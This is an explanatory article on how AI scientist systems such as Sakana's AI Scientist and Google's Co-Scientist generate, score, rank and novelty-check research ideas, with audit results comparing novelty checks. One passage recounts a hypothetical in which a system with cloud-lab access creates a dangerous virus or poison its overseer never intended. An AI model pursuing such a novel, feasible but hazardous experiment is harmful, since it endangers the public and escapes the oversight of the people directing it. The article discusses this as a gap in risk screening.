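# How automated AI scientist systems choose research ideas, and whether they screen them for risk

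## What AI scientist systems are and where they choose ideas

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to do all or much of a research project. A person supplies a topic, and the software proposes ideas and sorts them. Some systems also run the experiments and write the paper. Two prominent examples are the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Google's Co-Scientist.

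A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The input text is called the prompt. Depending on the prompt, the output may be a research proposal, code, a criticism of someone else's proposal or a number. When a model rates an idea 8 out of 10, it generates the 8 in the same way as the rest of the text, so the rating may not be based on any measurement.

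An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. The surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any action it contains (such as searching the literature or running a script), and adds the result to the next prompt. For example, when an experiment in the AI Scientist crashes, the program sends the faulty code and the error message to a coding agent, which writes a patch. Co-Scientist has six specialised agents and a supervisor that assigns them work. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), all of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, and they differ mainly in their instructions. The "peer reviewer" that criticises a hypothesis therefore uses the same family of models as the "generation" agent that proposed it.

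An AI scientist pipeline links such steps, from proposing ideas to reporting results, so that each step's output becomes the next step's input.

### The two main systems

Scripps AI Enablement, in *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, dates the first AI Scientist preprint to August 2024 and the second version to April 2025. The first version is template-based, meaning that people give it working code that reproduces a standard training run, and the system modifies that code to test its ideas. The second is template-free and writes its own code. *Nature* published the combined work online on 25 March 2026 as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The same team's longer manuscript, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, includes a supplement with the prompts, the settings and a list of failures.

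The template-free version drew attention for its result in a peer-review test. The team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

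Google announced its system, "AI co-scientist", on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), and a preprint appeared the same month. The *Nature* version came out on 19 May 2026, the same day as a paper on Robin, another multi-agent research system. According to Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop. Google DeepMind also opened registration for individual researchers on 19 May, with access to follow in stages over the following weeks (*Co-Scientist*, 2026). Researchers get access through Hypothesis Generation, which Google describes as an experimental tool built with Co-Scientist (*Gemini for Science*).

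The main difference between the two is that The AI Scientist tests the ideas it chooses, while Co-Scientist only proposes them. The AI Scientist's experiments are, for now, all computational and all in machine learning. Co-Scientist gives a scientist a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments, and people decide what to take into the laboratory. The AI Scientist can therefore waste computing time on a bad idea before anyone has looked at it, whereas an expert has to accept Co-Scientist's ideas before they are tested.

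### From research goal to review

Each system starts with a research goal. In the template-based AI Scientist, the code template sets the goal by fixing the subject. For the workshop test, the team gave the template-free version the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning. Co-Scientist accepts anything from a sentence to a long document with hundreds of earlier publications attached, and turns it into a working plan with preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. A system can reject a goal before generating any ideas, and Google DeepMind has built classifiers to flag unethical goals.

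The systems then generate ideas. The AI Scientist stores each idea in a growing archive, as a structured record whose fields include a title and an outline of the experiment. The prompt for each new idea includes the earlier ones so that the model can propose something different, and the model has a few rounds to revise each proposal. Co-Scientist's generation agent finds and reads papers through web search. It also simulates debates among imaginary experts and takes the hypothesis each debate produces.

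The systems score ideas after generating them or in the same step. In the template-based AI Scientist, the model that writes an idea also rates its interestingness, feasibility and novelty from 1 to 10. Whether a low rating eliminates an idea depends on how the developers use the ratings in the next step. Co-Scientist filters ideas more explicitly. Its reflection agent gives each new hypothesis a quick first review, without searching the web, and discards those that look flawed, already known or otherwise unsuitable.

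The novelty check compares the remaining ideas with published work. The AI Scientist queries Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and drops an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps too much. Co-Scientist first reviews hypotheses without web search, then uses web search in a fuller review of those that pass. The order of these early steps can vary. The workflow diagram by Lu and colleagues puts the novelty check before "scoring and archiving", but the template-based prompt asks for the ratings together with the idea.

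The two systems differ most in how they rank ideas. Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs, in a tournament with chess-style ratings. Hypotheses that lose stay in the system but fall in the ranking. Top-ranked hypotheses get debates of several turns, while lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison, and the agent that creates new hypotheses from old ones uses those at the top. An idea can therefore drop out without anyone rejecting it, because the system stops developing it. The AI Scientist has no such tournament for ideas and makes its comparisons later, among versions of an experiment.

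A person or the software then decides which ideas to run. The AI Scientist can move from idea to experiment without human approval, but for the workshop Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, but among many others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair point about the papers' content, but people rather than the pipeline still chose which three the reviewers saw. Co-Scientist is designed to leave the final selection to the scientist.

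Running the experiments also filters out many ideas. The template-based version allows an idea up to five experiments, each with up to four further attempts after an error and a time limit of two hours. The template-free version builds a tree of attempts, each limited to one hour, through four stages: a first working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt to carry forward, and the system drops the other branches. Yamada and colleagues report that the template-based version fails to execute a significant fraction of its ideas, and that the code that does run can contain errors that are hard to catch without reading it.

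In the last stage, The AI Scientist writes a manuscript, and a separate component, the Automated Reviewer, produces five reviews and merges them into one verdict of accept or reject. The experiment has already run by then, so a rejection can keep a weak paper out of circulation but cannot recover the computing time or undo anything the experiment did. Sakana AI designed the system so that reviews can also inform later ideas. Co-Scientist has no equivalent stage. Its run ends with an overview of the best hypotheses, and people write any paper that follows.

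### Why the filter matters

These systems can generate many ideas cheaply. When Sakana AI launched the AI Scientist in 2024, it said that taking one idea to a finished paper cost about $15, and generating the idea accounts for only a fraction of that. In one published example, the AI Scientist started from a single seed idea and worked through fifty more variations on the same topic. Google DeepMind says Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions.

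However, Yamada and colleagues found that the AI Scientist often produces very similar ideas in different runs. After watching it work, they also judged that it lacks what researchers call taste, the sense of which odd results are bugs and which are worth pursuing. If they are right, generating more ideas does not help much by itself, and the steps that choose among them matter a good deal.

Those steps ration the resources that remain scarce. Gottweis and colleagues say they rank candidates to direct scientists' time and computing resources to the most promising ones. Their work on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, provides the clearest numbers. The team restricted Co-Scientist to a list of 2,300 approved drugs and looked for ones that might work against a cancer they were not developed for. Cancer specialists received the thirty top-ranked candidates for this disease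 and chose five for laboratory testing, where three inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. In a related search for drug combinations, an expert needed less than an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the output and choose what to test.

Three successes out of five drugs is encouraging, but specialists in the disease chose the drugs from the top of the system's list, so the result does not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the expert choice. The tests were also done on cells in a dish, which is far from showing that the drugs would work in patients.

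A filter for research ideas can pass a poor idea or reject a good one. The first error is easy to see because it eventually leads to a failed experiment or a weak paper. Developers who only look at the ideas that passed will tend to miss the second, because nobody runs the experiments for rejected ideas.

### New, doable and permissible

Whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on whether it is new, whether it can be done, and whether it should be done. A system can assess one of these well while ignoring another.

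Whether an idea is new depends on what others have already published, so the model's own impression is a poor substitute for a literature search. The AI Scientist's fifty-idea series was about grokking, in which some neural networks suddenly start to handle unfamiliar examples long after memorising the familiar ones. Idea 20 was to prune a network down to a small part that still learns. The model rated it 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, but the literature search then marked it as not novel. The seed idea of the series is labelled "novel", though its novelty rating was only 4.

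An idea can also be only partly new. In a second leukaemia search, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. One of its suggestions, a compound called KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines. Earlier research had explored the compound's biological target in this disease, though not the compound itself, and the system's own review rated the novelty as moderate.

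Whether an idea is feasible depends on the resources available to carry it out. The template-based prompt limits ideas to the code and data provided, and the template-free prompt rules out anything beyond the budget of an academic laboratory. Feasibility conflicts with novelty to some extent, because the system's creative ideas are often too hard for it to implement correctly, as Yamada and colleagues note. Lu and colleagues suggest that the same approach could extend to automated chemistry laboratories, where the system could carry out experiments that today's AI Scientist can only propose.

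An idea can score high on novelty and feasibility and still be one that should not be pursued. Sakana AI gave an example when it launched its system. If someone asked the system to find new and interesting biological materials and gave it access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments on remote instructions, it could make a dangerous virus or poison without its overseer intending it. The substance might well be new, and it would certainly be feasible, because the robots would have made it. The usual scores can therefore favour a dangerous idea, since they reward both novelty and feasibility, and feasibility is what turns a bad idea into an actual hazard.

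Human research has separate institutions for judging whether a study could cause harm. Yamada and colleagues, for example, needed approval from a university ethics board before sending machine-written papers to human reviewers. AI scientist pipelines differ in whether their own criteria for ideas cover harm. Co-Scientist's five default criteria are alignment with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. The template-based AI Scientist rates its ideas for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, but not for whether the experiment could hurt anyone.

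## How the AI Scientist generates ideas and scores them

The supplement to Yamada and colleagues' paper includes the short prompt that the template-based AI Scientist uses to generate ideas.

Before the system generates ideas, someone has to choose a template and run its unmodified code once as a baseline for later results. According to *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, a Japanese walkthrough of the software, a single command then starts the whole run, with the number of ideas as one of its settings. Each template comes with one or two deliberately basic seed ideas. A typical seed changes the batch size, the number of training examples a network processes before each adjustment. In the runs Yamada and colleagues report, the system had to add fifty ideas of its own.

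### The template-based prompt

The prompt opens by giving the model the role of an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to write a paper that advances the field. The software then inserts a description of the task, the full text of the template's main script, and a list of the ideas so far. The instructions that follow are to propose the next "impactful and creative" idea that the model can investigate with the code provided. The idea should have significance beyond one dataset or model.

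The reply has two parts. In the first, the model describes in free text the motivation for the idea, the plan, the desired results and how the idea differs from earlier ones. In the second, it fills in the idea record in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. The record ends with the model's own scores for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Because a language model generates text in order, it produces these scores after arguing for the idea. That may well raise the scores, though Yamada and colleagues report no comparison with a prompt that puts the scores first.

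The model then rereads and revises its proposal in up to three rounds of reflection, and it may stop early. It's unclear how much this helps. The team tried the same technique on the Automated Reviewer, the component that grades finished papers, and found no consistent gain. The reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 72% without reflection, 72% with one round and 70% with two. This is only weak evidence about the ideas, because revising an idea is a different task from judging a paper.

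### The archive of earlier ideas

The system's archive is the list of earlier ideas in the prompt. It gives the model material for variations but doesn't reliably prevent repetition. In the fifty-idea series on grokking, the model repeated ideas even though it was instructed to justify how each one differed from the existing ones. Ideas 15 and 46 are both named `mutual_information_grokking`, and both propose tracking how much information the network's internal layers carry about its outputs. Ideas 20 and 47 are both named `lottery_tickets_grokking`, and both prune the network in repeated rounds. Ideas 19 and 32 have different names, but both raise the learning rate (the size of the network's adjustments) for short periods to see when this affects grokking.

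Sakana AI says the system can run in an open-ended loop, using earlier ideas and feedback to improve the next generation of ideas. The published prompt has a place for earlier ideas but no separate place for experimental results or reviews, so any feedback would have to be included in the list of ideas.

### One idea record

Idea 2 in the grokking series, a typical record, compares SGD and Adam, two standard methods of adjusting a network's weights during training.

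| Field | What it is for | Idea 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Short label for the software | `optimizer_grokking` |
| Title | Heading for the eventual paper | "Optimization Dynamics and Grokking: Comparing SGD and Adam with Different Learning Rate Schedules" |
| Experiment | Outline of the code changes and measurements (condensed here) | Train with each method under two learning-rate schedules, repeat with different random seeds, and compare when and how fully grokking occurs |
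| Interestingness | Self-score | 9 |
| Feasibility | Self-score | 8 |
| Novelty | Self-score | 8 |
| novel | Result of the literature search | true |

The software, not the model, adds the last field after the literature search. The record therefore contains two separate judgements of novelty, a number from the model and a yes or no from the search.

The experiment outline names the settings to vary and the quantities to record, in enough detail that a graduate student could start work from it. But the record contains no reasons for the scores, such as why this idea is a 9 for interest rather than a 6.

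### Ratings without definitions

The prompt defines the scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility in the same way, as "a rating from 1 to 10 (lowest to highest)". The only further guidance is to be "cautious and realistic". An idea could be interesting to a grokking specialist, to a conference reviewer or to a wider public. Novelty could be relative to the archive or to all published work. A high feasibility score could mean that the code will probably run, or that the experiment will probably answer the question, which is a much stronger claim.

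The developers also didn't tell the model what standard each idea score represents, although the scales used for the system's finished papers do define their scores. On the form used by the people who reviewed its workshop papers, a 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 7 meant a good paper. The Automated Reviewer follows the guidelines of a major conference, where a 4 is a borderline reject.

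Without anchors, nearly all the ratings land in the same place. Counting the scores of the fifty generated ideas in the grokking series gives this distribution:

| Score | Interestingness | Feasibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 19 |
| 9 | 48 | 13 | 30 |

Every score was between 6 and 9 out of 10. The interestingness score is almost the same for every idea, so it is little use for choosing between them. Adding the three scores together doesn't help much either, because nine ideas tie for first place with 27 points and another 21 tie for second with 26. These scores come from one run with one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and other models may spread their ratings more widely.

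Feasibility scores vary the most, but the reasons aren't always obvious. The model gave a 6 to Idea 15, which estimates its information measure with a simple method that sorts values into bins. It gave an 8 to Idea 46, which trains an additional neural network to estimate much the same thing. The two plans differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is hard to see what standard would make the second one easier.

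The archive may contribute to the bunching. If the earlier records go into the prompt with their scores attached, the model's next rating follows a long run of nines, and a program that predicts how text continues is likely to write another nine. The seed idea has a 6 for interestingness and a 4 for each of the other two criteria, and the first generated idea has 8, 7 and 7. From idea 4 onwards, every interestingness score is a 9. That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model may rate its own proposals highly whatever came before.

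An instruction such as "cautious and realistic" probably can't fix the problem either. Yamada and colleagues tested a similar instruction on the Automated Reviewer, telling it to reject papers when uncertain. The share of rejected papers that it wrongly accepted fell from 45% to 18%, but the share of accepted papers that it wrongly rejected rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, so the instruction made the reviewer stricter but not much better at telling good papers from bad ones. A request for caution could plausibly lower every idea's score in the same way without changing the ranking.

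### Whether anything reads the scores

Yamada and colleagues write that experiments begin "once a promising idea is selected from the archive", but they do not say whether the system picks the ideas with the highest scores. They give no formula for combining the scores and no minimum score that an idea has to reach. The supplement's list of settings for the template-based version includes the number of reflection rounds and the number of literature searches, but no score threshold.

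The only automatic filter the paper describes between proposal and experiment is the literature search. A trial published by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, is consistent with this. In that trial, the run stops if no idea passes the comparison with existing research. The user's first attempt, with the small model GPT-4o mini, ended there. A second attempt, with the larger GPT-4o, produced one idea that passed, and the user took it on to the experiments.

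The results also suggest that the system did not pursue only a few top ideas. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a template on diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, 37 of 51 ideas ended in a compiled paper, so the pipeline must have tried at least 37. Across all twelve combinations of model and template, 269 of 616 ideas ended in a paper. Many ideas did not, but the explanations Yamada and colleagues give are about failures in execution. GPT-4o struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language for the manuscripts, and DeepSeek Coder often produced edits that the coding tool could not process.

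The paper and its results suggest that the system tries every idea that passes the literature search, whatever its score. But they don't rule out that the software uses the scores to decide which ideas to run first. Only the launch script in Sakana AI's public repository could settle that, because the paper's phrase about a "promising idea" fits both possibilities.

The scores could still have an effect even if no later step uses them. Having to rate feasibility may lead the model to drop an unworkable plan during reflection, and a person browsing the archive can use the scores as a rough guide. Yamada and colleagues do not measure either effect.

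### The debt to open-endedness research

The archive comes from research on open-endedness, which tries to build algorithms that keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed goal. Yamada and colleagues credit this research and cite, among others, a 2015 paper by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. Clune is also one of the senior researchers behind the AI Scientist.

Many algorithms in this field work like breeding. The program keeps a collection of items, takes one, changes it at random, tests the result and decides whether to keep it. In Mouret and Clune's version, the collection has a compartment for each type of solution, and a new solution replaces the one in its compartment only if it performs better. This preserves variety because a good solution of one type cannot replace solutions of other types.

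In the AI Scientist, the language model makes the changes to research plans. It can read a plan about batch size and write a sensible one about model size, whereas a random change would usually produce nonsense. Yamada and colleagues call the model a "mutation operator".

Deciding which ideas to keep is harder. Being different isn't enough, because a program could try batch sizes of 64, 65, 66 and so on forever without repeating itself. Researchers want ideas that differ in interesting ways, and nobody has a good formula for that. Some researchers therefore use a language model to judge which ideas are interesting. The model was trained on an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what is worth doing, so it may have learned enough about what they find interesting to be useful, without its developers having to define "interesting".

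The best case for leaving "interestingness" undefined in the prompt is that any definition the developers wrote would probably be too narrow, and the system could satisfy it while its ideas got duller. But this only works if the model's judgement distinguishes between ideas, and a model that gives 48 out of 50 ideas the same score can't guide a search. The judgement also has to affect which ideas are kept. As the paper describes it, the AI Scientist borrows the growing archive and the machine-made variations from open-endedness research, but doesn't use the interestingness score to select ideas.

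### What counts as feasible with a template

In the template-based version, an idea is feasible if the system can test it by editing the code it has. The prompt rules out additional resources or datasets, so ideas for the grokking template are limited to a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and four artificial datasets based on simple mathematical operations.

The AI Scientist works by modifying a training script, which favours two kinds of idea. The first changes one ingredient of the script and checks whether grokking comes sooner or later. The series varies model size, weight initialisation, activation functions and the way the network encodes each symbol's position. The second adds a new measurement, such as the entropy of the network's internal representations, and plots it next to the learning curve. Both are respectable forms of research, but an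 idea that needs a new dataset, a much larger network or a mathematical proof doesn't fit this approach, however good it is.

The prompt's fixed wording leaves out some of the most important practical limits, including the maximum of five two-hour experiments per idea. Idea 34 proposes to train the network from 50 random starting points, at three learning rates, on every dataset. With four datasets, that makes 600 training runs in ten hours, or one minute per run if they are run one after another. The model gave this plan a 9 for feasibility. That score may have been right, since the networks are small, but the model couldn't have done this calculation from the prompt's wording.

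Staying close to the template also makes it harder to find something new. A second template trains a small language model on standard texts, including Shakespeare. Yamada and colleagues note that researchers have studied and optimised this task so thoroughly that the AI Scientist has difficulty finding significant improvements. The easiest changes to popular code are the ones that other people are most likely to have tried already.

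### The template-free version

In the template-free prompt, the model's role is instead an "experienced AI researcher" who writes ideas that resemble "exciting grant proposals". Each idea should start from a simple question, observation or hypothesis, and the model is explicitly encouraged to be very creative. It receives a description of the topic and the proposals so far. For this step the developers use o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

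At each turn, the model either searches the literature or submits a finished idea, and it must search at least once before submitting. If it finds a similar paper, it can change direction while developing the proposal. Between turns, it receives a reflection prompt with instructions to consider the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility, avoid unnecessary complication, and keep to the spirit of the original idea unless something is clearly wrong with it.

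The finished record has a name, a title, a short hypothesis, a discussion of related work, an abstract, a list of experiments, and a field for risk factors and limitations, but no numerical scores. The model no longer rates interestingness, though the instructions still ask for an "interestingly new" proposal and suggest "very interesting and simple interventions" as one possibility. The model is asked to consider novelty and feasibility while revising, but it doesn't have to score either.

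Dropping the scores seems reasonable given how little they distinguished between ideas in the grokking series, although Yamada and colleagues don't explain the decision. Without scores, software can no longer sort the ideas by a number, so a person or another model has to read the proposals.

The prompt limits ideas to what "an academic lab could afford". This is broader than the template-based rule because it allows new code and new datasets. It is also vague, since one lab may have a single GPU and another a cluster. The same sentence requires that the work can start "from the provided codebase". That is odd for a version designed to write its own code, and may be left over from the earlier system.

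In practice, the system has tighter limits than an academic laboratory. Each attempt in the template-free pipeline has one hour, while a laboratory can run an experiment for a week. The system can load data from Hugging Face, a public repository, and its instructions list ten example datasets, including handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. People have to download any other data and explain to the model how to use it.

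For the successful workshop paper, the system carried out a much smaller plan than the one it proposed, which an academic laboratory could easily have afforded. The proposal was to add a penalty during training to encourage compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The plan was to test this on two standard synthetic benchmarks, on machine translation and on turning questions into formal queries, and to compare it with rival methods. In the finished paper, the system tested the penalty on artificial arithmetic expressions with one older type of network, an LSTM, and found that it didn't help. One of the human reviewers still recommended acceptance but asked for experiments on other tasks.

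People checking ideas for the workshop judged them more practically, by whether current language models could realistically carry them out. The choice of idea also depended on the available data. For the paper on a real-world application, the team changed the prompt to steer ideas towards fields such as agriculture and public health, and selected several public datasets. From 136 ideas, they chose one that fitted a dataset of crop pest images.

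The template-free version can cover many more subjects, but it still favours ideas that a short script can test on already prepared data. Another example in the supplement has the same basic design as the compositional one. It adds a penalty during training, this time to stop a network from relying on misleading cues such as colour, and first tests it on coloured handwritten digits. A study that requires collecting new data, recruiting participants or training a very large model would be much harder for the system, even where a university laboratory does such work routinely.

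## How pipelines check whether an idea is new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based AI Scientist for their paper *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They found that the yes-or-no label from its novelty check affects what happens to an idea next, but the scores the system gives its own ideas are not used again.

### The AI Scientist's search loop

The check is a short loop around a language model. The prompt contains the idea, the task description and the template's code, and it instructs the model to be a "harsh critic for novelty". Each round then goes as follows:

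1. The model receives the results of the previous search (in the first round there are none) and reasons briefly about the idea.
2. If it has reached a verdict, it writes that the idea is novel or not novel, and the loop ends.
3. If it hasn't, it must write one search query. Semantic Scholar returns the top ten results with their abstracts, and the next round begins.

The software labels an idea not novel after ten rounds without a verdict. The first round has no search results, and results from a query written in round ten arrive too late, so at most nine searches can inform the verdict. Together they provide up to 90 abstracts, or fewer if searches return the same papers.

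According to the prompt, which Yamada and colleagues reproduce in full, a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or its authors. This favours papers the model remembers from training. The search is most needed for recent or obscure papers that do the same thing under another name, but these are much harder to find this way.

The instructions also mix two standards. The model should reject an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with it, and should also check that the idea contributes enough for a new conference or workshop paper. A small variation that nobody has published could meet the first standard and fail the second. Applying both standards, and counting undecided ideas as not novel, should make the check strict.

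### Four other designs

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 pipelines. Almost all of those that generate ideas assess novelty in some way, but they differ a lot in how they use the result.

CoI-Agent (short for "Chain of Ideas") checks an idea by writing up to three search queries and reading up to five results for each. It rejects the idea only if a paper is nearly identical to it. It then sends that paper and a summary of it back to the generator, which writes a new idea, with no cap on the number of attempts. If the search finds nothing, the idea passes.

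The template-free AI Scientist has no separate novelty check. The model records what it finds in its searches in the proposal's related-work field, and no step produces a verdict that software could act on. The search results are sorted by citation count, which puts recent papers at a disadvantage.

ResearchAgent, a system that drafts and revises research proposals, rates an idea's originality from 1 to 5 without searching for new papers. The rating and comments guide revisions and help choose the best version, but the system doesn't reject ideas for low ratings.

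ARC (short for AutoResearchClaw) compares words and doesn't use a language model for this step. Its main measure is the Jaccard similarity between the keywords of the idea and those of a paper:

similarity = (keywords in both) / (keywords in either)

If two texts each have ten keywords and share four, they have 16 distinct keywords between them, so their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. A paraphrase with different vocabulary scores close to zero even if the method is identical. ARC's output is advice to a person, who can proceed, change the idea to set it apart from earlier work, or abandon it.

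### A test for both kinds of error

A novelty check can make two kinds of error: passing an already published idea, or rejecting a new one, which is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues built one set of ideas to measure each error and ran seven existing checks on both sets. When a check needed a language model as judge, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For known ideas, they took 100 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had picked as spotlights in 2026. All had first appeared online after March 2026, so the judge couldn't have seen them in training. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each abstract as a proposal for future work in four versions, each harder to recognize than the last. The first only changes "we did" to "we propose", and the second paraphrases the whole text. The third changes the motivation, reorders the contributions and drops the method's name. The fourth starts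 from a different theoretical problem and replaces specific numbers with general statements, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work. For the last two, the model also had to confirm that the core contribution was still the same.

For each of these copies, the checks searched a small pool rather than the whole literature. The pool held the original paper and up to 19 of the earlier papers most closely related to it. The team dropped five papers whose pools contained no related papers, which left 95 papers and 380 disguised copies. The team then removed the originals from the pools and ran the checks again. Without the original, the same proposal counts as new, so a good check should pass it.

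New ideas are harder to collect because nobody can prove that an idea is new, so the team used hindsight. It chose 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, each cited by at least 50 papers after March 2026, and had Sonnet 4.6 write 100 ideas based on each. Claude Opus 4.6 then split each of the 3,000 ideas into its contributions and compared them with the eight closest papers from before the cutoff and, separately, with the eight closest from after it. An idea counted as later realised if the later papers established at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers established none. The team drew 400 ideas at random from the 407 that qualified.

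This construction is clever, but the term "later realised" overstates what it measures. An idea qualifies if researchers went on to publish one of its contributions, even if nobody carried out the rest.

### What the checks rejected

The table includes ScholarEval, a standalone tool that scores an idea against a supplied set of papers, and ClaimNov, the team's own method. It also includes the filter that Si and colleagues built for a study in which human experts rated machine-written ideas. That filter compares an idea with the most similar papers one at a time and rejects the idea if any paper addresses the same problem with the same approach.

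| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template-based | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 |
| AI Scientist, template-free | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 |
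| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.22 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 |

Informedness is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The template-based AI Scientist caught all 380 copies but also rejected 51.8% of the ideas that were later realised, so its informedness is 1.00 − 0.518 = 0.48. A check that rejects everything or passes everything scores 0. Si and colleagues' filter also catches every copy, but it rejects almost everything. ResearchAgent's score is negative because it rejected the new ideas more often than the copies.

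Another weakness of The AI Scientist's perfect catch rate is that the system named the original paper in only 292 of the 380 cases it caught. This was even though Liu and colleagues gave it credit if any of up to three papers it named was the right one.

Suppose 100 ideas are checked, half of them already published. At the audit's rates, the template-based AI Scientist would pass none of the published ideas and about 24 of the new ones. CoI-Agent would pass one or two published ideas and about 48 new ones. Unless experiments are very expensive, testing one or two published ideas is a much smaller loss than rejecting about 24 more new ones.

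Both checks used the same judge model, so the model can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is the difference in their prompts. CoI-Agent's prompt has the model judge whether an idea is nearly identical to existing work, whereas the AI Scientist's has it act as a harsh critic and judge whether the idea is a sufficient contribution. Liu and colleagues didn't swap the prompts to test this directly, but an experiment with their own method supports it.

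### Judging one claim at a time

ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim, it retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from earlier papers. A language model rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). The software converts a rating ℓ to e = (ℓ − 1)/4 and combines the ratings, highest first, so that each counts half as much as the one before:

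coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

With ratings of 5, 3 and 1, the values of e are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the coverage is 1.25/1.75, or about 0.71. The claim's novelty is 1 minus the coverage, or about 0.29. The proposal's score is a weighted average of the novelty of its claims, with problems weighted most and resources least. Sonnet 4.6, rather than the score, determines the verdict. It reads the claims with their closest matches and decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the proposal describes.

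In one variant, the team kept this material but told the judge to reject the proposal if any earlier paper established its central claim. The variant caught all 380 copies, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 56.8%, similar to the AI Scientist's. The judge was the same model, so the stricter rule was enough to produce both results.

Most good research builds on earlier work, so a good novelty check should pass ideas that combine known and new contributions. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking 100 ideas that were later realised and adding a contribution from an existing paper to each, leaving the original new contributions intact. ClaimNov passed 91 of them, CoI-Agent 76, the template-free version of the AI Scientist 29 and the template-based version 18.

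They also rewrote as proposals 160 submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in which a reviewer had apparently objected that an earlier paper had already made one of the contributions. The template-based AI Scientist rejected 53% of the submissions that the conference had accepted and 40% of those it had rejected. The labels are noisy, since human annotators judged only 59 of the objections in a sample of 100 to be genuine. But the conference's decisions are on record, and the novelty check did not predict them.

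### How far to trust the audit

The 51.8% figure is probably too high. Human annotators looked at 45 of the later-realised ideas and confirmed 28 as new relative to the earlier papers. After weighting for how the team drew the sample, an estimated 60% of the full set was new. The template-based AI Scientist rejected 11 of the 28 confirmed ideas (39%), and the template-free version rejected 14. When GPT-5, a model from another company, chose which ideas were new, the template-based version rejected 42.6% of them. The true rate may therefore be closer to 40% than to 50%.

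For three checks, the auditors had to make up their own rule for what counted as a rejection. ResearchAgent never rejects ideas in normal use, so they counted a rating of 3 or below as a rejection. They added a pass-or-fail line to the template-free AI Scientist's prompt, so the 39.2% is based on a verdict that the real system doesn't give. ScholarEval looks useless in the table because the auditors rejected only ideas with an average score of zero or below. At the best threshold for this data, it would have caught 359 copies with a false-alarm rate of 29.5%.

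ClaimNov, the team's own method, has only a small lead over CoI-Agent, and the two are statistically level on whole proposals once the analysis accounts for many ideas coming from the same source papers. More worryingly, ClaimNov's 97% catch rate may not hold for ideas that repeat earlier work unintentionally, rather than as disguised copies. It rejected only 18% of the generated ideas that a model had matched to an existing paper. Those matches are unreliable, but of the 17 later-realised ideas that annotators judged already done, ClaimNov rejected none and CoI-Agent two. A low false-alarm rate may partly mean that these checks catch only near-copies.

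All of the material is AI research in English, and Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals. The biggest difference from real use is that the pools are small and fixed. Finding one paper among 20 is far easier than finding it among millions, so the audit mostly tests the judge rather than the search.

### Known ideas that passed

When Beel and colleagues let the AI Scientist search the real literature, it made the opposite mistake. They gave the template-based version a task on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more using GPT-4o. The novelty check labelled all twelve novel.

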